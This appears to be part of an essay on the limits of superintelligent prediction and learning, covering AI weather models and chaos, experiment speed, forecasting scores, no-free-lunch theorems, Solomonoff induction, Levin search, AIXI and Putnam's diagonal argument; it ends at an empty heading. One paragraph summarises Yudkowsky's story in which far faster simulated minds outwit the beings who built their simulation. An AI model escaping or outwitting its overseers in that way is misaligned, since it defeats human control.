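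Oddly, the models do this without the butterfly effect. In a simulation based on physics, a minute change to the starting conditions grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, minute changes grow at the same modest exponential rate as larger ones. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the effect in four newer models that produce a range of forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth at small scales. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. Its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the small-scale spread of the physics-based ensemble and never caught up. The comparison used only one starting date, in June 2021.

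Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this by training 12 networks of identical design on records of Lorenz's toy atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Some records were more complete than others. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When networks were trained on the complete data, their errors grew rapidly, much as they do in Lorenz's system, and their forecasts were about seven times worse.

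The same trade-off appears in Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model with versions that use different time steps. Its 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and its 1-hour version for only 2 days, though the 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error. If the explanation is right, the AI models forecast well partly because they learn the average effect of small motions without tracking each motion. More detailed knowledge of a chaotic system doesn't necessarily improve predictions of it.

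Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit most directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions of GraphCast, another AI weather model, that would bring its forecast closer to the weather that actually followed. They found such changes for all 732 starting times they tried in 2020, cutting the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of these cases, a longer search produced forecasts that stayed useful for 27.5 days and did detectably better than chance for 33. The changes were about as large as the errors already in ordinary weather records.

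Vonich and Hakim argue that if small-scale chaos destroyed all information about large weather patterns within two weeks, no starting conditions should produce a good month-long forecast. But they found their starting conditions using data on the weather that followed, and have no method for finding them in real time. Some of the improvement also comes from cancelling GraphCast's faults. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The search had limited freedom simply to fit the answer, though, because it could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the forecast had to match.

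I think the result is a reason to doubt the exact figure of two weeks, but it doesn't prove that anyone will forecast a month ahead. The evidence for that figure was never very strong. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report that extrapolated from one early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. Later experiments with better models put the limit at about 15 days, or 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. So chaos does limit forecasts, but estimates of the limit have changed, and even a machine that could forecast twice as far ahead as we can today could not predict next year's weather.

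### The pace of experiments

Many questions that don't involve chaos still require data that nobody has yet. In his reply to Aaronson, Pinker argued that science depends on particle accelerators, space probes, laboratories and clinical trials, whose data accumulate "at a rate set by the world". He concluded that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much.

He is surely right about this, but the size of the speedup depends on the field. Suppose a project takes ten years, nine of them spent on thinking and one on experiments that have to wait for the thinking. If the thinking goes a thousand times faster, it takes just over three days, and the project finishes in about a year, roughly ten times faster. If instead the experiments take nine years and the thinking takes one, the same speedup saves less than a year, making the project only about 11% faster. An exchange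 in the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a rocket, which a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design much sooner than a human team could, but which somebody would still have to build and test.

These sums treat the experiments as fixed, but a better scientist may need fewer, may run several at once, or may notice that an old dataset already contains the answer. Pinker partly anticipates this when he says that progress depends on searching the tiny part of the space of theories where the true ones are likely to lie, and that this takes quality of thought as well as speed. Aaronson replied that he had already assumed the quality, since his sped-up Einstein has the original's talent for finding the right theory. It can also propose experiments to human physicists, though the wait for results would feel excruciatingly long to it.

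Weather forecasting also shows how badly people can misjudge the amount of data a task needs. One old method was to search the records for a day when the whole atmosphere looked almost exactly as it does today, and then see what happened next. By one estimate, this method would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The AI models work with about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the networks learn a smooth rule instead of looking for near-identical days, can apply what happened in one region to another, and can ignore the small-scale motions that make the atmosphere look so complicated. Someone who had treated 10³⁰ years as the minimum for any possible learner would have been wrong by a factor of more than 10²⁸.

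### How much a few images can tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took the idea of learning from little data to an extreme in his story "That Alien Message" (2008). People in a world with a much higher average intelligence than ours receive a few images from outside their universe, years apart, and use the time between them to work out a great deal about the senders' physics. They are in fact living in a simulation, and they think far faster than the beings who built it, whom they eventually outwit. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

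The pseudonymous blogger titotal replied in 2023, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, that such data fit far too many theories. Three frames give the apple's height at three moments. Some curve of constant acceleration passes exactly through any three such points, so the frames can't test whether the acceleration is constant, let alone show what causes it. Near the earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton are also smaller than one part in a billion, whereas a webcam measures position to perhaps one part in a thousand. The frames therefore don't record the difference, and no amount of thought about them would reveal it.

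Yudkowsky might answer that he only said the machine would be considering general relativity, not that it would know the theory to be true. A mind with enough time could list every reasonably simple theory of motion, and Einstein's would be on the list. Besides the apple's position, a single frame from a cheap webcam contains several million bits of information. In principle each bit can cut the number of surviving theories in half, so 30 well-chosen bits are enough to pick one out of a billion. But the bits have to be relevant to the question, and most of those in a picture of an apple concern the lighting, the color of the grass and the noise in the sensor. A clever observer may learn something about optics or botany from them, but not about tiny corrections to gravity.

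The dispute with titotal is therefore about information, so faster thinking wouldn't settle it. If two theories predict the same pictures, a faster mind only discovers this sooner, and it must then rely on its prior, such as a preference for simpler theories. The dispute between Pinker and Aaronson is partly about speed, because they agree that experiments take time but disagree about how much a faster mind could do while it waits. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster gains most where the evidence already exists but nobody has understood it, and much less where it must wait for new evidence, as in a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

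### Forecasting human affairs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that good human forecasters are already near the limit.

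A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, helps to separate the two parts of this claim. If you give an event a probability q, your score is (q − 1)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better and a perfect score is zero. Suppose the best probability that anyone could give on the available evidence is p. Then your score will on average be

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error, which a better forecaster can remove, but nobody can remove the first without new evidence. If the leading candidate in an election has a 70% chance of winning, a person who forecasts 60% will score 0.22 on average, and a machine that forecasts exactly 70% will score 0.21. No forecaster could do better than the machine, and it will reliably beat the person over many such questions. But its forecast leaves the winner of this election nearly as uncertain as the person's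 does.

An AI system has since won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus, a forecasting site where people and machines can enter the same tournament. This counts against any claim that machines can't match good human forecasters. It is weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because luck plays some part in who finishes first among many entrants, and because they had in mind teams of trained people, who usually do better than individuals. Repeated wins by a clear margin over such teams would refute the prediction. But even a machine that won every season could be only slightly ahead, since a ranking doesn't measure how close the winner came to certainty.

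The irreducible part of the uncertainty may also be smaller than it looks. The 70% in the example depends on the evidence available, and a machine that reads every local newspaper or commissions better polls might justify a forecast of 90%. It would then have an advantage over people who were already making the best use of what they knew. At some point the remaining uncertainty would come from decisions that voters haven't made yet, and more reading wouldn't reduce it.

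*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines would be only modestly better than people at prediction, but its examples show that a small advantage can still matter a great deal. A chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. A trading program that can predict five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market. Both have these advantages without being able to predict what the board or the market will look like in a month.

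## No-free-lunch theorems: what they prove and when they apply

Chess players and trading programs succeed by exploiting patterns in chess and in markets. The no-free-lunch theorems show that if you assume no patterns at all, no search or learning method beats any other on average. Some critics of superintelligence have taken this to mean that general intelligence is impossible.

### The theorem for search

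David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, and William Macready published the theorem for search in 1997. A search method looks for a good point in a finite set, such as the cheapest of many delivery routes. All it can do is try a point, see its value, and choose another. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem roughly as follows. Consider every function that assigns one of finitely many values to each point. Take any two methods, a and b, that never try the same point twice. Run both for the same number of steps, and score them by any measure that depends only on the values they have seen. Then for every possible score k,

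number of functions on which a scores k = number of functions on which b scores k

So the methods have the same average score, and also the same number of excellent, mediocre and terrible results.

The smallest interesting case is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points. There are eight such functions, which we can write as 000, 001, 010 and so on. Suppose you are looking for a 1 and try the points from left to right.

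| Steps to the first 1 | Functions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 4 |
| Two | 010, 011 | 2 |
| Three | 001 | 1 |
| Never | 000 | 1 |

If you search from right to left, different functions appear in the rows, but the numbers stay the same. Changing your plan along the way doesn't help either. If the first point has the value 0, four functions remain, and each of the other two points has a 1 in exactly two of them. The general proof works the same way. Whatever values you have seen so far, the functions that fit them divide evenly among the possible values of any point you try next.

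One odd consequence is that a method that always moves uphill is, on average over all functions, just as good at finding the lowest value in a landscape as one that moves downhill. Wolpert (2020) explains this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*

### The theorem for learning

Wolpert had published a similar result in 1996 for supervised learning, in which a learner gets examples with their correct labels and predicts the labels of new ones. In the three-point case, suppose the learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. If it sees 00, the function is either 000 or 001, and its guess is right for one of them. The same holds if it sees 01, 10 or 11, so any rule for guessing is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

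Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature, color and smell. If each feature has two possible values, there are eight kinds of bowl and 256 ways to label them tasty or not. Once you have tasted six kinds, only four of the 256 labellings fit what you have tasted. Your predictions for the last two kinds will be entirely right under one of these labellings, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one.

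The theorem generalizes this. If all labellings are equally likely and the training examples leave out at least one kind, every learning algorithm has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the kinds it has not seen. A fuller version allows labels that depend partly on chance. The theorem assumes that error is measured only on unseen kinds and that each prediction is scored as either right or wrong. It can fail with other measures of error.

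Wolpert's favorite illustration compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, the standard way to choose between learning methods, you hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Both are rules for getting from data to predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and they do equally well on average over all labellings.

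### When the search theorem fails

Now suppose that only three of the eight functions can occur: 001, 011 and 111. Because all three end in 1, two simple methods suit them. A search that starts from the last point always finds a 1 in one step, whereas a search that starts from the first point and works forward takes three, two and one steps, for an average of two. A learner that always guesses 1 for the third label is also right every time.

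In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found the exact condition for search. If each function in a set is equally likely, all methods do equally well on the set, by every measure, if and only if it is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any function in it among the points always gives a function in the set. The set above is not closed, because swapping the first and last values of 001 gives 100, which is missing. The set 001, 010 and 100 is closed, so every search order takes two steps on average to find the 1. By Igel and Toussaint's formula for such cases, if n of N points are good, finding the first good one takes (N + 1)/(n + 1) steps on average, which here is 4/2.

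Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, count them by grouping functions that have the same values in a different order. If the values are 0 and 1, each group contains all functions with a given number of 1s. Reordering the values can turn any function in a group into any other, so a closed set must contain all of a group or none of it. Three points give four groups, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. Eight points give nine groups, so only 511 of about 10⁷⁷ non-empty sets are closed.

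This count alone doesn't show that the theorem is irrelevant in practice, because the problems people care about are not a random selection and might form one of the rare closed sets. Igel and Toussaint answer that in most real problems some points are neighbors, and the values of neighbors are related. On a map of heights, for example, a beach doesn't normally lie next to a mountain peak. If you cut the map into squares and shuffle them, some of the resulting maps will have a beach next to a peak, so the set of realistic maps is not closed.

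They also consider functions that are not equally likely. The theorem then holds exactly when any two functions in the same group have the same probability. For three points, 001, 010 and 100 must be equally likely, and so must 011, 101 and 110, but 111 could be far more likely than any of them. A distribution picked at random almost never meets this condition. Igel and Toussaint add that when the condition fails, a better method is only possible, and they call this possibility a "Free Appetizer". You still have to find the method, and its advantage may be small.

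Other exceptions come from changing the setup:

- Some search methods return to points they have already tried, which *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows is enough to break the theorem's conditions. A method that tries every point twice before moving on is slower on average than one that doesn't.
- When the points are real numbers instead of a finite set, the theorem survives only in a few extreme cases, such as when every function is constant, according to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014).
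- *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) looks at the 24 possible orderings of four items and the roughly 16.8 million ways to label each ordering 0 or 1. It finds restricted sets of these functions on which some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others, as the theory predicts.

Wolpert and Macready proved in 2005 that self-play, where the aim is to find a strong player by testing candidates against opponents, is an exception to the no-free-lunch theorems. In a simple example, you have two possible moves, your opponent has two possible replies to each, and each of the four outcomes is a win or a loss for you, so there are 16 possible games. A move is safe if it wins against both replies, and you can test two of the four outcomes before choosing a move.

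One method tests a single move against both replies, keeps it if it wins twice, and otherwise switches to the other move. It finds a safe move, meaning one that wins against both replies, in 7 of the 16 games. Another method tests each move against one reply and picks a move that won. It finds a safe move in only 6. So the first method is better even though all 16 games count equally. The search theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only scores based on outcomes the method has seen, and this score also depends on replies the method never tested. This exception probably isn't the main reason self-play has worked so well in Go, since Go has plenty of structure for a learner to exploit.

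### Chollet's argument against general intelligence

In his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until machines were far ahead of us. One of his arguments was that general intelligence does not exist, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and that human intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being human", just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, has also used the theorem to argue against general intelligence.

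In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it proves only that you can't beat brute-force search on random problems. He thought citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in more detail in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded). He compares several ways to predict the flips of a coin that may be biased. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

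(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6 on the next flip. If the coin really lands heads 73% of the time, a fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% probability is the best possible, but Laplace's rule will be close to it after a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which the fixed rule doesn't. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads and never does better, while a person soon spots the pattern. Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method that weighs every program consistent with the data, would be more general still. Yudkowsky concludes that some methods are more general than others in a world like ours, even though none is better than the rest across all possible sequences.

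He adds that a more general method need not do much worse in a patternless world. One way to measure the loss is to score a predictor by the probability it gave to the whole sequence that occurred. Suppose there are 1,000 flips and exactly 500 are heads. Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability about 25 times lower than a predictor that always assigns heads a 50% chance. If 730 are heads, it gives a probability about 10⁴⁶ times higher. There is still no free lunch, because any predictor's probabilities for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences must add up to 1. But since nearly all of those sequences have about as many heads as tails, taking a little probability from each of them frees enough to enormously increase the probability of the few that are strongly biased.

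The theorem's average gives every sequence equal weight, so sequences with no pattern dominate it. Someone who believed all sequences were equally likely would see a thousand heads in a row and still give tails a 50% chance on the next flip. Yudkowsky points out that people can function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the Moon obeys the same regularities as Earth, such as the charge of an electron.

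I think Yudkowsky and Aaronson are right about the theorem. It rules out universal intelligence, in the sense of beating chance on every possible task. But people also do no better than chance when averaged over all possible functions, and they have still discovered quantum mechanics and built computers. A machine could make a century's worth of scientific discoveries in an afternoon and still do no better than chance on that average. Chollet's essay also argues, without relying on the theorem, that intelligence depends on bodies, surroundings and culture. Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in the essay, and Boaz Barak agreed with parts of it, but neither accepted that it had shown an intelligence explosion to be impossible.

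### Whether neural networks favor simple data

One learner could be good at many real problems if those problems share some structure and the learner's biases match it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether this is true of neural networks. They propose that real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that short programs can produce them, and that neural networks are biased toward such data.

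They first proved a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Suppose n examples get random labels from C classes. A classifier's loss is the average of −ln(the probability it gave to the correct label), so someone who gives every class the same probability has a loss of ln C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p has a loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2/n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

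Here K(p) is the classifier's complexity in bits, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language. A classifier can beat guessing on random labels only by, in effect, storing some of them. With a million random labels in two classes, a 10,000-bit classifier can reduce its loss by only about 1%.

Real labels, unlike random ones, often have patterns that a network can use to compress them. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on several tables of data and two standard collections of small images, then used the trained networks to compress the labels. A label that the network gives probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits to store, so confident correct predictions save space. Even with the compressed network and decoding program included, the total size was well below that of the raw labels for the images and most of the tables. This makes it extremely unlikely that those labels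 were random.

They then tested whether a network designed for one kind of data could learn another. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on these images. Neighboring pixels had no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures didn't help, but it still made good predictions for new rows. A mathematical bound based on the simplicity of the trained network accounted for most of its success.

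Goldblum and colleagues ran their language model experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3, which date from 2019 and 2020. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

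GPT-3 could have learned its preference for simple strings from its training text, so the researchers also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random parameters. When these copies generated strings of ten binary symbols, strings that repeat a short block came up far more often than they would by chance. The untrained networks could also be used to predict the next symbol of a simple string, although their average accuracy over all possible strings must be exactly 50%. Training strengthened the preference.

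Goldblum and colleagues argue that a human expert doesn't have to choose the right network for each task, because cross-validation can do it. They calculate that if you used 20,000 examples to pick the best of 100 million candidates, there would be an over 99% probability that the chosen network's error on new examples from the same source was within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. This doesn't contradict Wolpert. In a patternless world the guarantee would still hold, but every candidate would have an error of about 50%, so choosing between them would be pointless.

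These results are good evidence that one kind of network can learn many unrelated tasks, but they don't show how far this extends. The data sets come from collections that researchers use to test learning methods, and people are less likely to collect and share data in which nobody can find a pattern. What counts as "simple" also depends on the programming language, and a formula with three arithmetic operations is a narrow test. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, fail on some simple problems with recursive structure because they can do only a limited amount of computation on each input. So a network that favors simple solutions can still fail to find a short solution that exists.

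### What justifies assuming a structured world

Learning has worked so far, but that doesn't prove it will keep working. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the 18th century. Logic can't show that patterns will continue, because there is no contradiction in a world where they stop tomorrow. Arguing that they will continue because they always have is circular, since it assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of the first half of Hume's argument.

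In 1996 Wolpert said that people have no formal justification for using a learning algorithm unless they can show that the world favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has to justify an assumption too. His seemingly neutral assumption that all labellings are equally likely implies that the next label is a coin toss, however many examples you have seen. This assumes that learning is impossible, so all learners turn out to be equally good. Wolpert also argued that no algorithm comes out ahead if you average over all the ways of weighting problems, not just the equal one. But that average requires a weighting of the weightings, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no more reason to accept it than the equal weighting of problems.

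By 2020 Wolpert was stressing that the theorems in no way advocate giving all problems equal weight. He uses equal weighting as a tool for comparing methods. He says the more important result is a formula for a method's expected performance, which multiplies each problem's probability by how well the method does on that problem, then sums over all problems. Performance therefore depends on how well the method suits the problems that are likely to occur.

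He also warns that you can't defend a method just by saying that real problems are not all equally likely. In the three-point example, if 001 and 110 are common and the other functions are rare, the distribution is far from uniform, but a learner that sees two equal labels and predicts that the third will match will usually be wrong. You need to say which problems are common, and Wolpert thinks that appeals to Solomonoff induction do this by assuming a preference for short programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* replies that this assumes only that the environment has structure of some unspecified kind, and that our world is clearly full of structure.

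Cross-validation still puzzles Wolpert. Scientists argue about almost every other assumption in machine learning, including whether to prefer simple theories, but nobody seriously proposes choosing the method that predicts worst. Yet nobody has stated mathematically what this shared confidence assumes about the world. Two methods can have the same average performance even though one sometimes wins by a margin that the other never achieves. Wolpert speculates that such differences might eventually give a reason to prefer cross-validation.

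Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the demand for one assumption that justifies all learning is a mistake. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of confusing the claim that every inference from experience needs some assumption with the claim that there is one assumption every inference needs. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. A doctor who predicts how a drug will affect a patient assumes that the patient resembles the people in the trial, but she doesn't need a view about whether the universe as a whole is orderly.

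On their account, most standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user considers possible. A Bayesian learner, for example, can't start without a prior. We can ask such an algorithm to do well if the model is right, and there are many proofs of this kind. These proofs give a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite without implying that it works in every possible world.

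This leaves a weaker no-free-lunch theorem, which doesn't depend on averaging over problems. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this result, which rules out an algorithm that learns everything any algorithm could learn. They also admit that their answer to Hume is incomplete, because the doctor's assumption about her patient needs support from earlier evidence, which rests on further assumptions. But a human scientist faces the same regress, so the regress is no reason to think machines must learn less than people do.

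## Universal learners: what exists on paper and what cannot exist

Solomonoff induction eventually learns to predict every sequence that a program can generate. No algorithm can do this, and Solomonoff induction can only because it is not an algorithm. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff wanted to overcome shortcomings in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of induction. The best-known argument against a universal learner was also aimed at Carnap.

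### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff treated data as the output of a computer running a random program. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, describes the method roughly as follows:

1. Choose a universal machine that reads its program from one tape, bit by bit, and prints its output on another. This is the reference machine.
2. Fill the program tape with coin flips. The chance that they begin with a particular program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
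3. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the string x. To find it, add up the weights of all the programs that print x, counting each program only as far as the last bit the machine needs.
4. After seeing x, give the next digit a probability of M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)) of being 1, where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data so far are 0101010101, the shortest program that keeps alternating is 20 bits long, and the shortest program that prints these ten digits and then a 1 is 30 bits long. The first program then has 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the method would give the next digit a 99.9% probability of being 0.

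Now suppose the data come from a random process, such as a biased coin, and that a program of k bits can calculate the true probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the method's probability and the true one, and square it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the standard bound on the expected total of these squares over an endless sequence:

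k ln √2 + c ≈ 0.35k + c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on the process. For a 1,000-bit process, the total is at most about 350, apart from the constant. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points has a squared error of 0.01, so the method should make at most about 35,000 forecasts that bad, even if the sequence runs to trillions of digits. The method will learn that a fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, but it won't learn to predict the flips.

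If the sequence involves no chance, the method favors the wrong digit at most about k times. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a closely related bound in a few lines, and similar reasoning works here:

1. A program of k bits generates the sequence, so before any data arrive the method gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ.
2. Whenever the method favors the wrong digit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2. The probability it gave to the whole sequence so far then falls by at least half.
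3. That probability can never drop below 2⁻ᵏ, so the method can't favor the wrong digit more than k times.

*The New AI* reports another result by Marcus Hutter, that the method makes essentially no more errors than any other predictor, even one that knows the true process from the start.

These guarantees are weaker when k is large. A 1,000-bit program is only as long as 125 characters of text. A program that reproduced everything a robot's camera records might take a trillion bits, and the bound would then allow a trillion wrong guesses. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then suddenly gets questions about linguistics. Its errors will rise again. This is consistent with the theorem, because a process that covers both subjects takes many more bits to describe.

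Often, though, only some of the digits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a learner that has to tell black-and-white films from color ones. The rule is simple, but the films are so complicated that a bound based on the complexity of the whole sequence is useless. They prove that if a k-bit program can apply the rule within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels grows no faster than about k³(log k)⁴, however complicated the films are. For more general patterns hidden in a sequence, their bound grows exponentially with k, and they don't know whether a better one exists. So the method can learn a simple rule from complicated data, but perhaps much more slowly than one might expect from the original theorem.

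The method is uncomputable, for the same reason that Kolmogorov complexity is. You can approximate M(x) by running more programs for longer, and your estimate will only go up, but you won't know how much weight you have missed. For practical work, Solomonoff advised finding the set of programs with the largest total weight in the time available.

### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a universal search that a computer can actually run. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Levin search runs every program in parallel, gives each k-bit program a 2⁻ᵏ share of the computing time, and checks their outputs until it finds a correct solution.

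If some program of k bits solves the problem in t steps, Levin search takes at most about 2ᵏ × t steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2ᵏ does not depend on the problem's size. So Levin search factors numbers as fast as the best possible method, up to a constant factor, even though nobody knows that method.

The constant factor makes Levin search useless. If the shortest useful program has 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Suppose this program needs a million steps. A supercomputer that does a billion billion steps a second could run it in a trillionth of a second, but Levin search on the same computer could take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

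People regularly write programs thousands of bits long, so they must be doing something better than this kind of search. They reuse methods that worked on earlier problems. In a programming language with the right commands built in, the 100-bit program might shrink to 30 bits, and the factor would fall from 10³⁰ to about a billion. Levin's constant is therefore the slowdown from searching with no relevant knowledge, and a machine that had learned a lot about programming would avoid some of it.

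### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Solomonoff's method only predicts. Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, called AIXI, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it as follows. In each cycle the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that produces the observations and rewards. A policy π is a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect in ν, counting later rewards for less and adjusting the scale so that the total lies between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value of

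Υ(π) = sum over all computable environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so simpler environments count for more. (Strictly, the sum also includes some environments that a program can only approximate from below, as with M(x).)

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Hutter proposed the same sum as a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this sum. But even AIXI doesn't succeed at every task. One environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the agent does, so no policy can score exactly 0 or 1. "Universal" refers to the range of environments in the test.

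The weights have a large effect on the score. A 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so doing 0.1% better in the first makes up for failing almost completely in the second. Most tasks that people would call difficult take far more than 20 bits to describe. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (the preference for simple hypotheses) that motivates these weights.

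AIXI and the universal intelligence measure are both uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a program can only approach an agent's true score in the limit, so the measure is hard to turn into a practical test. Leike and Hutter show that some computable policies score as close to AIXI as you like, because a program could store AIXI's first few actions in a table and ignore the rest. But if each cycle can bring any of ten results, a table for 100 cycles would need about 10⁹⁹ entries, and there is no general method for filling it in.

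### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Carnap wanted a formula for how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this project could not succeed. He set two conditions for such a formula. It should eventually lead us to expect any computable pattern that the data keep following, and it should itself be computable. Putnam showed that no formula meets both conditions. Solomonoff's method meets the first but is not computable.

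*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) gives a short version of the proof. It starts with any program P that reads the digits so far and guesses the next one.

1. Run P before there are any digits, and make the first digit the opposite of its guess.
2. Show P that digit, and make the second digit the opposite of its new guess.
3. Continue in the same way forever.

P is wrong every time. The sequence is computable because a program made up of P and a few extra lines can generate it. A predictor that gives probabilities also fails. If you always choose the digit it rates less likely, it does no better than chance.

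For example, suppose P first guesses 0 and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. The procedure generates the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the procedure would then generate a different sequence that defeats it.

The argument also gives another proof that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. If a program could always work out which digit the method favors, the procedure could use that program to generate a computable sequence on which the method always guesses wrong. But the method makes only finitely many wrong guesses on any computable sequence, so no such program can exist.

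Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*), because for every learning machine there is another that learns everything the first one can and more. Belot shows how to build the better machine by combining the old one with a second that learns some sequences the old one can't. The combination starts with the old machine and switches between the two after every mistake. If either machine eventually stops making mistakes on a sequence, so does the combination, because after that point it never switches away from that machine.

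This supports both sides of the debate about superintelligence. It confirms that no program can be a universal learner in the full sense, but it also means that no program, and no person who works like one, is the best possible learner. Putnam thought that human science did better than a fixed formula because scientists can take up new hypotheses as people think of them. That advantage is real only if people can think of hypotheses in a way that no program could. Belot considers it plausible that every learning method a natural or artificial agent can carry out is computable. If so, some computable sequences defeat human scientists too.

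### How common failure is

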